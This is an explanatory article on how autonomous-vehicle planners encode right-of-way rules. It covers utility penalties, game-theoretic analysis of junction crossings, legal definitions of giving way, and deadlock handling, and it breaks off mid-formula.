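# Right-of-way rules in autonomous vehicle planning: how they coordinate road users and what penalties for breaking them do

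## Right-of-way rules and the utility function of a planner

Right-of-way rules determine who goes first where the paths of two road users meet. An autonomous vehicle has to apply them through its planner, the part of the driving software that chooses the vehicle's next manoeuvre or path. One way to build the rules in is to have the planner score every manoeuvre it could make and subtract a fixed penalty from the score of any manoeuvre that breaks a rule.

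### Two cars at a junction

Two cars approach a crossroads with no signs or lights, in a town where traffic keeps to the right. Car A, an autonomous vehicle, is heading north. Car B, driven by a person, is heading west and approaches from A's right. Each car is 30 metres from the middle of the crossroads and moving at 10 metres a second (36 km/h), so both will get there in three seconds.

The patch of road that both paths share is the conflict zone, and only one car can safely occupy it at a time. If the zone is 4 metres long and each car 4.5 metres, a car at this speed needs 0.85 seconds to pass through it. The cars collide if they arrive less than 0.85 seconds apart and neither changes speed. If B arrives five seconds after A, neither needs to give way. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026), a study of how to test driving software, defines two vehicles as in conflict only when they approach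 the same place within a set time limit of each other. Crossing paths are the simplest case, but conflicts also arise where one lane merges into another and where two vehicles meet head-on on a road with room for only one.

The cars can avoid the collision if one of them arrives just a second or two later, but each driver would rather the other one wait.

Traffic law has several rules for who goes first. At junctions without signs, the usual rule is priority to the right. The 1968 Vienna *Convention on Road Traffic* makes this the default for countries that drive on the right, while California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* gives priority to whoever arrives first and uses priority to the right only to break ties. Signs replace the default. A yield sign requires drivers to let traffic on the other road pass, and a stop sign also requires them to halt first. At an all-way stop, where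 every approach has a stop sign, drivers leave in the order they arrived. Traffic lights give the approaches turns and, under the Convention, override priority signs. Vehicles wait for pedestrians at crossings, and everyone makes way for an emergency vehicle with its lights or siren on. Wisconsin DMV's *Motorists Handbook* also gives priority to traffic already in a roundabout and to oncoming traffic when a driver turns left.

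These rules use different criteria, but each requires one side to wait. The Wisconsin DMV explains right of way to new drivers as "who goes first and who must wait". The road user who may go first is the priority holder, and the one who must wait is the yielding vehicle. In the example, B comes from the right, so B is the priority holder and A must yield. The Californian version gives the same answer because the two cars arrive together.

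Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2021), in *A taxonomy of strategic human interactions in traffic conflicts*, describe the priority holder as someone who can cross the conflict zone first, which leaves the holder free to wait. They call it "relinquishment" when the priority holder waits, as when B's driver waves A through, and "violation" when the yielding vehicle goes, as when A pushes in ahead of B. Only the violation breaks the rule, so a penalty for breaking it can fall only on the yielding vehicle.

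### How a planner chooses a manoeuvre

According to *A Framework for Learning Scoring Rules in Autonomous Driving Planning Systems* (2025), most modern planners generate a number of candidate manoeuvres, score them and keep one. PDM-Closed, a planner from *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (2023), is simple enough to follow step by step. It also drove well for its time, scoring 92 to 93 out of 100 in closed-loop simulation, where the planner's choices change what happens next. The best learned planner in the same comparison scored 72 to 73. PDM-Closed is still in use in 2026 as one half of a stronger system.

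PDM-Closed first predicts the motion of other road users in steps of a tenth of a second, assuming that each will keep its current speed and direction for the next eight seconds. Car A's planner therefore predicts that B will reach the conflict zone in three seconds. The forecast does not depend on what A does, so it leaves out the possibility that B will brake for A or speed up to get through first.

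Next the planner, PDM-Closed, generates fifteen candidates. It combines five target speeds, from a fifth of the speed limit up to the limit, with three paths along the centre of the lane and one metre to either side. With a limit of 50 km/h, the fastest candidates would bring A to the conflict zone a fraction of a second before B, too late to clear the zone before B arrives, and the slowest would bring A there well after B had left.

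The planner then simulates each candidate for four seconds, using a model of how the car would respond to its own controls, and scores the result for compliance with traffic rules, progress and comfort. This four-second period, called the planning horizon, is just long enough for A to cross the junction in the example. Anything that happens later, such as a gap in the traffic that opens in the sixth second, has no effect on the scores.

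Finally, the planner chooses the highest-scoring trajectory from a set of candidates, a step that *SparseDriveV2* (2026) writes as a one-line equation. PDM-Closed overrides this choice only if even the best candidate leads to a predicted collision within two seconds, in which case it brakes hard instead.

The car follows the chosen manoeuvre for a fraction of a second, then repeats the cycle with new information from the sensors. Bagnell (2024), in *AI Alignment*, describes the same loop at Aurora, a developer of self-driving trucks, whose software proposes, ranks and chooses manoeuvres many times a second. Because the cycle repeats, A is never bound by its plan. It may begin to brake for B, find half a second later that B has slowed down too, and score the manoeuvres differently.

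### The utility function and its penalty term

The formula that produces the scores is the utility function. Many engineers write it as a cost function, which is the same thing with the sign reversed, so that the planner looks for the lowest number instead of the highest. For car A a minimal version is a weighted sum of four parts:

U(m) = −D(m) − a·J(m) − b·K(m) − w·R(m)

Here m is a candidate manoeuvre and U(m) is its utility. D(m) represents progress, measured as the delay in seconds compared with driving on as if the road were empty. J(m) measures discomfort, for instance how far the braking exceeds what passengers find pleasant. K(m) is the predicted probability of a collision within the planning horizon. R(m) is 1 if A enters the conflict zone ahead of a priority holder it should have let through, and 0 otherwise. The weights a, b and w set how much each part counts relative to the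 others, and w·R(m) is the penalty term.

The delay has no weight of its own because every term is measured in seconds of delay, so a penalty of 4 is as bad as a four-second wait. If w is 4 and two candidates are equally safe and comfortable, A will wait up to four extra seconds to avoid going out of turn. If the wait would be longer, A goes. If b is 10,000, a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a collision is as bad for A as one second of delay. Multiplying the whole formula by a positive number would change no decision, since only the relative sizes of its terms matter.

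Published planners seldom express their weights in seconds, so the weights are hard to interpret without conversion. The cost function in *From Learned-Mode AV-Traffic Pairing to Planner Decisions* (2026) has weights of 100 for a predicted collision, 10 for coming too close, 1 for progress and 1 for comfort. Progress earns one unit for every 50 metres of route, so a predicted collision offsets 5 kilometres of progress, or 500 seconds at A's speed. Staying 2 metres from another vehicle for the whole horizon adds 2.5 units, or 12.5 seconds. *Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) has weights of 2.5 for collision, 1.5 for progress towards the goal and 0.8 for comfort. Its lower collision weight doesn't show that the planner is less averse to collisions, because each term has its own physical scale, such as half a metre for collision and five metres for progress.

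The first of these two cost functions has no term for traffic rules. If car A uses this planner, only the predicted contact and the narrow gap count against cutting in front of B. The planner will often yield correctly, but it does so because of B's position and speed, and it would do the same if A had priority.

Other cost functions do include the rules. *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision* (2025) uses a weighted sum of path length, smoothness, clearance from obstacles and a traffic-rule term, much like the formula above. The traffic-rule term steers the path away from prohibited areas, which a map can mark in advance. Right of way is harder to represent because whether A may enter a patch of road depends on who is coming and when they will arrive. The accuracy of R(m) therefore depends on how well the planner predicts B's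 movements and judges who has priority.

Some planners multiply some of their terms instead of adding them all. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) combines PDM-Closed with a learned planner. Its scoring formula averages time to collision, progress and comfort with weights of 7, 5 and 2, then multiplies the average by separate scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable surface and driving in the right direction. A candidate that scores zero on any of those three scores zero overall, however much progress it makes. If the terms were only added, enough saved delay could always outweigh a penalty of fixed size.

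### Utilities written by hand and rewards used in training

Engineers call PDM-Closed a rule-based planner because people wrote its decision procedure by hand. The term doesn't refer to traffic rules. The utility function above is also hand-written. A designer picks the terms and weights, and the software computes the sum for every candidate while the car is driving. Anyone who wants to know why A waited can look at the four parts of the sum. If the designer raises w from 4 to 6, the planner uses the new weight in its next decision.

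A reward can contain the same terms as a planner's utility function, but it is used during training. In reinforcement learning, a neural network drives, usually in simulation, and receives a numerical reward for how well it did. A learning algorithm then adjusts the network to make highly rewarded behaviour more frequent. *CarPlanner* (2025) is a planner trained this way, with a reward function that draws on expert driving. A designer can include a penalty for going out of turn in such a reward. After training, though, the network need not compute the reward, so raising the penalty has no effect until someone retrains the network. The behaviour the network learned may also differ from what the designer intended.

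Engineers also use the word "reward" for a scoring function learned from recordings of expert drivers. Bagnell explains that Aurora learns this function by looking for the one that makes the manoeuvres those drivers chose the most probable. On the road, it ranks candidate manoeuvres just as a hand-written utility does. Aurora combines it with some requirements that people designed directly, such as never leaving the roadway, partly because expert drivers provide few examples of very rare situations.

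However the numbers are obtained, a right-of-way penalty is added to a utility function that already gives the planner an incentive to yield. If B is coming through, going first raises K(m), and the weight on a collision is large. A driver in B who meets a car from the right waits for much the same reason, whether or not they think about a fine. The remaining questions are what the penalty adds to a rule that people already have reason to follow, and what it makes worse.

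## How a priority rule settles a conflict

### The crossing as a game

Car A's planner predicted B's movement and chose a manoeuvre to suit, while B's driver did much the same with A. Their meeting at the crossroads is a small game in the sense of game theory, because the best choice for each side depends on what the other does.

Suppose that each car can either go or wait, and ignore for now which one comes from the right. If one goes and the other waits, the one that waits loses 4 seconds and the other loses none. If both wait, they stop at an empty junction and still have to work out who moves, so each loses 8 seconds. If both go, they crash, which counts as a loss of 10,000 seconds for each.

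| Cost to A / cost to B, in seconds of delay | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | 10,000 / 10,000 | 0 / 4 |
| A waits | 4 / 0 | 8 / 8 |

The economist Robert Sugden describes the same game in *Coordination* (2005), with slowing down and maintaining speed as the two options, and ranks the outcomes in the same order. The game resembles chicken, except that a driver who waits at the crossroads wants the other to go, because if both wait, each loses 8 seconds. In chicken, a driver who swerves would like the other to swerve too.

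If B goes, A should wait, since a 4-second delay is better than a crash. If B waits, A should go, since going causes no delay and waiting would cause 8 seconds of it. The same reasoning applies to B. So "A goes, B waits" and "B goes, A waits" are both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither A nor B would gain by changing only its own choice. The total delay is 4 seconds in both, borne by B in the first and by A in the second, and nothing in the table favours one outcome over the other.

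Two drivers who choose separately may follow different equilibria. A may follow the one in which A goes while B follows the one in which B goes, and they crash. *Reliable Intersection Control in Non-cooperative Environments* (2018) describes the same problem in a more detailed intersection game for two vehicles. The game always has at least one equilibrium in which neither vehicle randomises, but it generally has several. The vehicles may prefer different ones, and their separate choices may not form an equilibrium at all.

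The crossroads game has one more equilibrium, in which both drivers choose at random. Let q be the probability that the other driver goes. Going then costs 10,000q on average, and waiting costs 4q + 8(1 − q). A driver is willing to randomise only if the two are equal:

10,000q = 4q + 8(1 − q), so q = 8/10,004, or about 0.08%.

If each driver goes with that probability, both wait in about 99.8% of encounters, one crosses while the other waits in about 0.16%, and they crash in roughly one in 1.6 million. Each driver's expected loss is almost exactly 8 seconds, nearly all of it from waiting. That is twice what the driver who yields loses in either of the other equilibria.

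Even the 8-second figure is optimistic, because it depends on somebody soon breaking the standoff. Suppose instead that each round of mutual waiting takes 4 seconds and puts both drivers back where they started. Let V be a driver's expected loss over the whole encounter, in seconds. The expected loss is 10,000q from going and 4 + (1 − q)V from waiting. Setting both equal to V gives q = 0.02 and V = 200. Each driver now loses an average of 200 seconds, about half of it from a 1% chance of a crash.

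Two cars with identical software may fail to settle who goes first at a junction if the software ignores right of way, because each faces the same situation and a deterministic planner gives both the same answer. If both relied only on PDM-Closed's constant-speed forecasts, each would expect the other to keep coming, so both would brake. Once both had stopped, each would expect the other to stay put, and both could set off together.

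### What a shared signal changes

Now suppose both drivers know that whoever comes from the left must wait. A, on the left, expects B to go and so prefers waiting (4) to crashing (10,000). B expects A to wait and so prefers going (0) to joining a standoff (8). A therefore waits and B goes, without a crash or a standoff. A driver who is equally likely to approach from either side loses an average of 2 seconds per encounter, compared with 8 for drivers who randomise.

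The rule helps by tying both drivers' choices to a fact that both can see, without changing any number in the table. The game theorist Robert Aumann generalized this idea in 1974 as the correlated equilibrium. Each player observes a signal and has a plan that assigns an action to every signal, and nobody gains by departing from their plan while the others keep to theirs. At a traffic light, for example, a driver facing red infers that the cross traffic has green and is better off stopping, whether or not there is a police car nearby. Priority to the right uses the geometry of the junction as its signal and needs no equipment.

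The biologist John Maynard Smith reached a similar answer by studying animal contests. In the hawk-dove game, two animals want the same resource, and each can fight for it ("hawk") or back down ("dove"). *Ownership and Trade from Evolutionary Games* gives a human version in which two strangers want the same parking space at a crowded mall. If a fight costs more than half the prize is worth and nothing distinguishes the contestants, the only evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning one that no rare alternative can displace once everybody uses it, is a mixture of fighting and backing down, so some contestants still get hurt. Under Maynard Smith's "bourgeois" strategy, an animal fights if it owns the territory and backs down if it is the intruder. Two bourgeois animals never fight, because one is always the owner and the other the intruder.

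The reverse convention, in which owners give way to intruders, works equally well in theory. Biologists sometimes call it paradoxical, and it may not be rare. *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks* (2018) simulated populations whose members visit one another across a changing network, and found the paradoxical convention more often than the bourgeois one unless the payoffs very strongly favoured the latter.

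*Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2017) simulated cars crossing a junction on a small grid. Each car scored 0 for a collision, 0.7 for stopping safely and 1 for moving on safely. When the software detected a new kind of conflict, it assigned each of four rules to a quarter of the cars: never give way, give way to the right, give way to the left, and always give way. Rules that scored above average then spread. In a worked example with two rules, half the cars never give way and half give way to the right. Giving way to the right scores 0.6 and never giving way scores 0.25, so after one round of copying about 59% of the cars give way to the right.

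Across 1,000 simulations, cars in conflicts where one of them had to stop settled on giving way to the right 49% of the time and to the left 51% of the time. They never settled on ignoring each other, and either rule prevented all collisions of this kind. Once every car followed the same rule, no car could improve its score by switching to another. The result depends on the scoring, which has to penalize collisions enough for cars to accept the delay of giving way. Within that limit, it is good evidence that cars need to agree on a side, but that either side will do.

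### Why drivers follow the rule without punishment

The philosopher David Lewis built a theory of such agreements in *Convention* (1969). For Lewis, a regularity in behaviour is, roughly, a convention when people conform to it, expect others to conform, and prefer to conform as long as the others do. They must also have common knowledge of all this, meaning that each person knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, the book also contains the first full philosophical analysis of the idea. The same encyclopedia notes that most accounts of convention since Lewis treat conventions as "up to us", in that neither human nature nor the rest of the world settles them.

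Lewis's coordination equilibrium is stricter than a Nash equilibrium. It requires that nobody would be better off if any one person, themselves or someone else, acted differently. The crossroads meets this condition. When A waits and B goes, A would lose another 4 seconds if B hesitated, so A also benefits when B uses its priority. Chicken does not meet it, because the driver who swerves would be better off if the other swerved as well.

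Sugden (1989), in *Spontaneous Order*, gives evidence that conventions of this kind don't rest on the law. Some British drivers drive without seat belts, with broken wipers or while drunk, even though drunk driving carries heavy penalties. Yet even drunk drivers usually keep left, because the risk of hitting oncoming traffic is a stronger reason to do so than the threat of prosecution.

Keeping left is an easier case than giving way, because drivers don't care which side they use as long as they match. *Spontaneous order* (Collins, 2013) describes three equilibria for two cars meeting head-on: both move left, both move right, or each picks a side at random with even odds. At a crossroads, one driver, A, has to lose 4 seconds and would prefer the equilibrium in which B waits. A can try to reach it by visibly speeding up, so that B's best reply is to wait. If this works, A saves 4 seconds,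 and B, having braked, has no reason to hit A. The rule is therefore self-enforcing as long as A expects B to go, but A has some incentive to make B hesitate. If penalties serve a purpose at junctions, it is probably to offset that incentive.

### Rules for machines that different people program

*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) describes a building full of mobile robots, each with its own programmer. One person can't program them all, and if the robots have to negotiate every encounter, they will do little else. The alternative is a "social law", a set of restrictions that every programmer accepts and may assume the others accept, such as keeping to the right of the path. Each robot loses some options but can rely on the others to follow the same restrictions.

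Their formal results concern robots moving on a grid of n rows and n columns. The simplest law sends all the robots along one snaking route through every point. This prevents collisions without sensors, but a robot may have to travel the whole grid, on the order of n² steps, to reach its neighbour. The researchers wanted something closer to ordinary traffic law for robots that can perceive others one step away. They observed that naive rules, such as giving way to a robot from the right, soon produce deadlocks, as when four robots arrive together and each has another on its right.

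Their more elaborate law lays a coarse network of one-way roads over the grid. At its junctions, the first robot to arrive goes first. Arrival order can't settle a tie, so robots travelling along columns go first when robots arrive together. Further rules limit turns on the network and prescribe how to move inside its blocks. If all the robots obey the law and there aren't too many of them for the size of the grid, they never collide, and a trip that would take t steps on an empty grid takes at most about t + 2n.

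*On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria* (Tennenholtz, 1998) examines when agents built by different designers have reason to follow a social law, since a designer may ignore a law that seems irrational. A social law is stable if no agent has an incentive to break it while the others keep it. Tennenholtz assumed cautious agents, which judge each option by the worst that could happen under the law. He also distinguished a convention, which fixes one action for each party, from a social law, which may allow several. Some encounters have a stable social law but no stable convention, and some have neither.

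Right of way is a social law in this sense. It forbids A to go ahead of B, but B may go or wait. Under Tennenholtz's definitions, the worst that can happen to A at the crossroads if it waits is an 8-second delay, when B hesitates too, while the worst if it goes is a crash. A therefore has no reason to break the law. Tennenholtz calls such a law quasi-stable. To be stable, it would also have to make every permitted action equally good for whoever takes it, and B does much better by going than by waiting. For a planner, this means that obeying the rule protects A from the crash but not from delay if B fails to move.

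### What has to be true for the rule to work

The argument so far holds only if both drivers see the same facts, apply the same rule to them and expect each other to follow it. Any of these conditions can fail at a real junction.

The facts that decide priority have to be easy to establish. Brad Templeton's 4brad blog post *Self-driving cars can use game theory to generate a better vehicle code* suggests that this is why priority became so rigid. In his account, cars became too fast for people to work out on the move who should go, so signs that always favour one road replaced case-by-case judgement. He expects robotic cars to make more flexible rules possible again, though people will still be driving among them.

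Living Economics' *Right Priority* describes a Belgian version of priority to the right in which a driver coming from the right lost priority by hesitating before entering the junction. The driver on the left had to judge whether a slowing car was hesitating or merely being careful. The two drivers could disagree, each believe the law was on their side, and collide. Because a driver could lose priority by showing caution, the rule had become closer to a game of chicken.

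Drivers also follow rules that are not in any highway code. A survey asked 1,276 Swedish drivers how often they would yield at ten imaginary crossings. None had a major road, so the driver from the right always had priority. The answers depended heavily on the other car's direction, the width of the roads and the other driver's behaviour, although the last two are legally irrelevant. Some respondents said they always yielded, some that they hardly ever did, some that they followed the rule most of the time, and some gave answers that varied from junction to junction. Respondents may have flattered themselves, but they had no obvious reason to invent a habit of yielding to cars on wide roads.

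Hydén, Svensson and Sakshaug (2007), in *Yielding behaviour and interaction at bicycle crossings*, observed real traffic for six hours at each of 25 crossings in Swedish cities. In their preliminary results, 30% of drivers failed to yield to cyclists even where signs and road markings required it, and fewer yielded where cars were moving faster. The crossing game suggests a reason. The sign supports the equilibrium in which the cyclist goes first. But a collision is more dangerous for the cyclist, who could die, and the driver knows that the cyclist knows this. That difference in danger supports a second equilibrium, which lasts as long as cyclists expect the car to go first.

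By the numbers in the table, B should go only if the chance that A also goes is below 8 in 10,004, so B needs to be more than 99.92% confident that A will yield. People don't have that much confidence in strangers, yet they use their priority all the time because they can reconsider during a real crossing. B can watch whether A's front end dips under braking and still stop if it doesn't. The table therefore overstates the danger of going first for anyone who can change their mind, but it correctly shows that doubt about A delays B even when A fully intends to yield.

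Drivers also enforce rules on each other without the police. *Sharing social space with strangers*, an analysis of ten focus groups about driving etiquette, found that people expected courtesy to be mutual, looked for a wave of thanks, and judged and sometimes punished those who broke the informal rules. An autonomous car programmed with only the written law will sometimes plan around expectations that local drivers don't share.

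### Adding a penalty for going out of turn

Now give A, the yielding vehicle, the penalty term from the previous section, set at k seconds. Only one cell of the table changes in a way that matters. When A goes and B waits, A pays k instead of 0. (If they crash, an extra k on top of 10,000 makes no difference.)

In the unlawful equilibrium, A goes and B waits. A now loses k by going and 8 by waiting when B also waits. If k is 5, A still prefers to go, and B still prefers waiting to crashing, so the unlawful outcome remains an equilibrium alongside the lawful one. The same is true for any k below 8. At 8, A is indifferent. Above 8, waiting is better for A whatever B does. If B goes, A loses 4 by waiting and 10,000 by going, and if B waits, A loses 8 by waiting and k by going. B knows this and goes. The unlawful equilibrium and the one with random choices both disappear, leaving only the lawful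 one.

A penalty below the threshold still slightly raises how certain A must be that B will stop before A goes. Without a penalty, A goes if it puts the chance of B going below about 0.08%. With a penalty of k, that limit becomes (8 − k)/(10,004 − k), which is 0.04% for a k of 4. The penalty therefore affects A's choice only when A is already almost certain that B will stop. When A is less certain, the weight on the collision is enough to make it wait.

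Such near-certainty is plausible, however. A planner with a good model of human drivers may conclude that B will brake if A pulls out, because people nearly always do. It can then take B's turn without crashing, and a collision term alone gives it no reason not to. A large k gives it one, so the penalty can stop a car from exploiting other people's caution.

The same k causes trouble when B has stalled. B's side of the table then has only one column, "B waits". With k at 20, A compares 20 seconds for going with 8 for waiting, and waits. Each time its planner runs again, the result is the same, because the seconds A has already lost are gone under either option and don't affect the comparison. A could sit there until somebody tows B away. With k at 5, A would have driven round B at once.

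B's driver may also wave A through. The law allows this, so the penalty should not apply, but a planner that works out priority from positions alone will apply the penalty k anyway. A and B then wait for each other, holding up the driver behind A.

No value of k avoids both problems. To remove the unlawful equilibrium, k must be large enough that A won't go when B waits, but to get past a stalled car, k must be small enough that A will. A flat penalty is the same whether B is waiting because A has bullied it, because its engine has died or because its driver is polite. A designer can accept one of the two problems or give the planner more information. For example, a penalty proportional to the delay that A imposes on B would be zero when B has stalled.

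B's driver also can't see k, which is a number inside A's software. A driver who meets A for the first time can judge it only by its movements and by what they have heard about similar cars. A penalty above the threshold makes A reliable, and after enough encounters people may come to expect that. The lawful equilibrium depends on B's driver having this expectation.

### Planners that solve the game

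Some planners compute an equilibrium themselves, so which equilibrium remains under a priority rule matters in practice. Shu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Making in Urban Traffic*, model an urban encounter as a differential game, in which the players steer and accelerate continuously instead of making one choice. Their framework derives each party's right of way from the traffic rules, uses it to set the parameters that govern behaviour, and looks for a Nash equilibrium. They tested it in simulation and on a full-size vehicle, which interacted safely with surrounding traffic while following the rules.

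*Game Projection and Robustness for Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Tseng and colleagues, 2023) uses a penalty closer to the flat one. In its example, three cars share one lane of a two-lane highway, and each chooses which lane to occupy over the next four seconds. Car 3 is catching up with the slower car 1. A car's penalty is 1 for a lane change and 4 for each half-second step it spends dangerously close to another car. A right-of-way term adds 1 when a car fails in its duty to a car with priority. In this scenario, the rear car must avoid a rear-end collision, and a car changing lanes must avoid the traffic already in the lane it enters.

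Three cars with two options each make eight combinations, and two of these are equilibria. In one, car 3 moves over and passes, as the rule requires. In the other, car 1 moves out of the way of the car behind it. Once car 1 is moving over, car 3 has no reason to do the same, and the right-of-way term doesn't change that. The paper's simulations reached both outcomes with the standard method, in which each car in turn picks its best reply to the others until none can do better by changing.

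Liu and colleagues used a potential function to choose between the lawful and unlawful equilibria. In games that have such a function, whenever one player changes its choice, the function changes by exactly as much as that player's cost. Minimising it gives, in one calculation, an equilibrium that is also good for the group. Their game doesn't have one, because right of way treats the two sides of a conflict differently, so they computed the closest game that does and minimised its potential. The only minimum was the lawful outcome. Without the right-of-way term, the two outcomes would have tied at one lane change each. A penalty of 1 was therefore enough to make a planner that minimises the potential choose the lawful outcome, but not enough to remove the unlawful equilibrium.

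The substitution changed no car's cost by more than 0.125. An equilibrium's robustness margin is the largest error in the costs that it is certain to survive, and equals half the smallest loss a car would incur by deviating alone. The margin was 0.5 for both the lawful and the unlawful equilibrium, so both survived the substitution and were equally robust by this measure.

The margin of 0.5 also applies to errors about people. A planner has to guess how much other drivers mind changing lanes or being close to another car, and the margin is only half the cost that the example assigns to a single lane change. If the guess is off by more than 0.5, the predicted outcome may not be an equilibrium for the actual drivers. Even with a perfect guess, the potential function selects a plan only for the car that computes it. If the driver of car 1 sees a car close behind and moves over, while car 3's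 planner selects the lawful plan and moves over too, the two cars will be in conflict again in the other lane.

Liu and colleagues also conclude that when a car has fewer and more distinct options, it loses more by picking the wrong one, so the margin is larger. This supports treating a junction as a choice between going and waiting. A planner can therefore rely more on a forecast that another driver will yield than on a forecast of exactly how hard that driver will brake.

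## Working out who must yield

Before a planner can apply the penalty w·R(m), it has to work out who has priority. In the example, A only had to detect that B was coming from the right. At real junctions, priority depends on signs, gradients, hand signals and the wording of the local law. The legal duty to give way is also narrower than a duty to go second.

### What the law means by giving way

Under Article 1 of the Vienna Convention, a driver who must give way may not continue a manoeuvre that might force other drivers to "change the direction or speed of their vehicle abruptly" (text from Overheid.nl, the Dutch government's law site, 2016). The definition does not specify the order in which vehicles pass, so a driver with plenty of room can cross ahead of a vehicle with priority and still have given way.

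Article 18 of the United Nations *Convention on Road Traffic* gives priority by default to vehicles coming from the right. It also requires all drivers to give way to trams at junctions, and drivers coming out of a dirt track or private property to give way to everyone on the road. Countries that drive on the left may choose their own rule, and Britain has no default side. The software sometimes needs to know the gradient as well as the vehicles' positions, because the convention normally requires the vehicle going downhill to pull in when two meet on a steep road too narrow for both.

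California's rules depend more on timing. The basic duty, as reproduced by PocketLaw, is to yield to any vehicle that has already entered the junction from another road. At an all-way stop, the state code as reproduced by Humboldt County settles a tie between two vehicles in favour of the one on the "immediate right". Where only one road has stop signs, Public.Law's *Vehicle Code section 21802* requires a driver on that road to stop and yield to any vehicle close enough to be an "immediate hazard". After that the driver may go, and the other approaching drivers must yield. Priority can therefore pass from one car to another, so a planner that determines it only once, on approach, could be wrong a few seconds later.

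The German road traffic code, published on the justice ministry's site Gesetze im Internet, also gives priority to the vehicle from the right unless signs say otherwise. Under section 8, the yielding driver may go on only if it is clear that they will neither endanger nor substantially impede the driver with priority. If the view is blocked, the yielding driver may edge forward until they can see. They must also show in good time that they will wait, above all by keeping to a moderate speed, so a car that brakes late and hard may break the law even if it stops in time. This duty to show the intention to wait addresses a problem from the crossing game, in which B could not see how A's software weighed the rule.

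An example shows how yielding differs from going second. Suppose A has stopped at the edge of the 4-metre conflict zone while B approaches from the right at 10 metres a second. If A accelerates at 2 m/s², it needs 2.9 seconds to travel the 8.5 metres required to clear the zone.

| B's distance from the zone when A sets off | Steady braking B needs to arrive just as A clears |
|---|---|
| 60 m | none |
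| 25 m | 1.0 m/s² |
| 20 m | 2.2 m/s² |
| 15 m | 3.3 m/s² |

A goes first in every row. With B 60 metres away, A has given way under any of these laws, because B's driver doesn't have to do anything. At 25 metres the driver has to slow down gently, and at 15 metres they have to brake firmly. "Abruptly" and "substantially" lie in between, and neither the Convention nor the German code attaches a number to them, so the designer has to choose a limit. If the limit is 2 m/s², R(m) is 0 when B is 25 metres away and 1 when B is 20 metres away. A real limit would also need to leave a gap between the cars, which the table does not.

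The legal definition also removes part of the difficulty with a stalled car. A would not impede a broken-down B by driving round it, so R(m) should be 0 and the size of the penalty should not matter. The planner still has to distinguish a stalled B from one that is only pausing, which is a problem of perception and prediction.

### A four-step procedure

Li, Yao and colleagues (2019) turned rules of this kind into a short procedure in *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Multi-Vehicle Interactions at Uncontrolled Intersections*. They were simulating traffic to test autonomous vehicles, and every pair of vehicles at a junction without signs or lights needed a leader, which has priority, and a follower. Their software takes the following steps in order and stops at the first one that identifies the leader.

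1. If both vehicles are already inside the junction, the one nearer its exit leads.
2. If at most one is inside, the one nearer the entrance leads. A vehicle that has already entered has a negative distance, so it always leads one that has not.
3. If the distances are equal and the vehicles come from neighbouring roads, the one on the right leads.
4. If that doesn't settle it, a vehicle going straight on leads one that is turning.

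Because drivers can't judge distances exactly, the software treats two distances as equal when they differ by less than a set margin. If all four steps fail, both vehicles count as followers and drive cautiously.

The roles then affect how each vehicle chooses its speed. A follower picks the action whose worst possible outcome is least bad. A leader assumes that the follower will do this and picks the best action in response, so it can act more boldly. A follower may enter the junction while the leader is still in it if their paths barely conflict, which is close to the legal idea of not impeding.

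In the original example, A and B are both 30 metres away, so the first two steps don't determine a leader and the third makes B the leader. If A is instead 5 metres closer, it will arrive half a second before B, and the cars will still collide if neither slows down. Li and colleagues' second step then makes A the leader if the margin is smaller than 5 metres. California's rule also gives A priority if half a second counts as arriving first. Under German law, B still has priority because it comes from the right and A would impede it. A planner with this procedure would therefore go ahead of B in Berlin, and no change to the weight w would correct it, since R(m) would be 0.

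The second step also ignores speed when it compares distances. If A is 10 metres from the entrance and moving at 2 metres a second, while B is 20 metres away and moving at 10 metres a second, A leads, even though B would arrive three seconds earlier. Li and colleagues' vehicles would probably still avoid a crash, because the later calculation uses speeds and a separate rule bars most actions that would hit a vehicle keeping its current speed. A designer who used only the four steps to set R(m) would lose that protection.

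### When every car must wait for another

Priority to the right can also fail to settle who goes first. If car C, heading south, reaches the crossroads at the same time as A and B, and all three are going straight on, the rule still gives an order. A has B on its right, B has C on its right, and C has nobody on its right, so C goes first, then B, then A. But if a fourth car arrived from the west at the same time, every car would have another on its right, and none would have priority.

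If car D also arrives, from the west, the result is the deadlock that Shoham and Tennenholtz described for robots. C has D on its right, and D has A on its right. A must therefore wait for B, B for C, C for D, and D for A, so none of them may legally go. Li and colleagues attribute this to a lack of transitivity, meaning that if A yields to B and B yields to C, it doesn't follow that A yields to C. Other orderings, such as order of arrival, avoid this problem if no cars tie.

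Article 18 of the Convention has no tie-break for this case, and California's rule for simultaneous arrivals covers only two vehicles. Under the general rule in section 11 of the German code, anyone who has priority must give it up if the traffic situation requires, so one of the four must yield, though the code doesn't determine which. In practice, a driver waves somebody through or starts to creep forward, and the others adjust.

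Li and colleagues copied this creeping in software that detects a deadlock when the first car in every lane has stopped and is set to stay there. Each of these cars then moves forward slightly with a certain probability, if that is safe. A car that moves is now nearer the junction than the others, so the second step makes it the leader. In one simulation, eight cars reached a symmetrical junction at the same moment, one on each approach lane, and all stopped. One crept forward and crossed, and the others followed in clockwise order. Four cars all turning left resolved their deadlock in the same way.

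The method works better than it might seem, because it doesn't need exactly one car to move. Suppose that each of the four cars creeps forward with probability p, far enough to exceed the margin. If two neighbours move together, they are both ahead of the other two, and the one on the right leads. If two opposite cars move, their paths don't cross, so both can go. If three move, one of them has no leader. Only two outcomes leave the circle intact, namely that nobody moves or that all four do. The chance of breaking it in one round is therefore

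1 − (1 − p)⁴ − p⁴,

which is 68% when p is a quarter and 87.5% when p is a half. The cars have to draw their random numbers independently, or they would all creep or all stay put together.

### Writing the rules in logic

A procedure such as Li and colleagues' mixes the legal rule with assumptions about how drivers behave. Other researchers write the rule separately, as a formula that a computer can check against a recorded or planned drive. Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff did this for junctions in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2022). Temporal logic adds operators for time to ordinary logic, such as G for "at every moment" and F[0,3] for "at some moment in the next three seconds". A simplified rule in this style for the duty to give way is:

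G( enters(A) ∧ priority(B, A) → ¬F[0,3] brakes_hard(B) )

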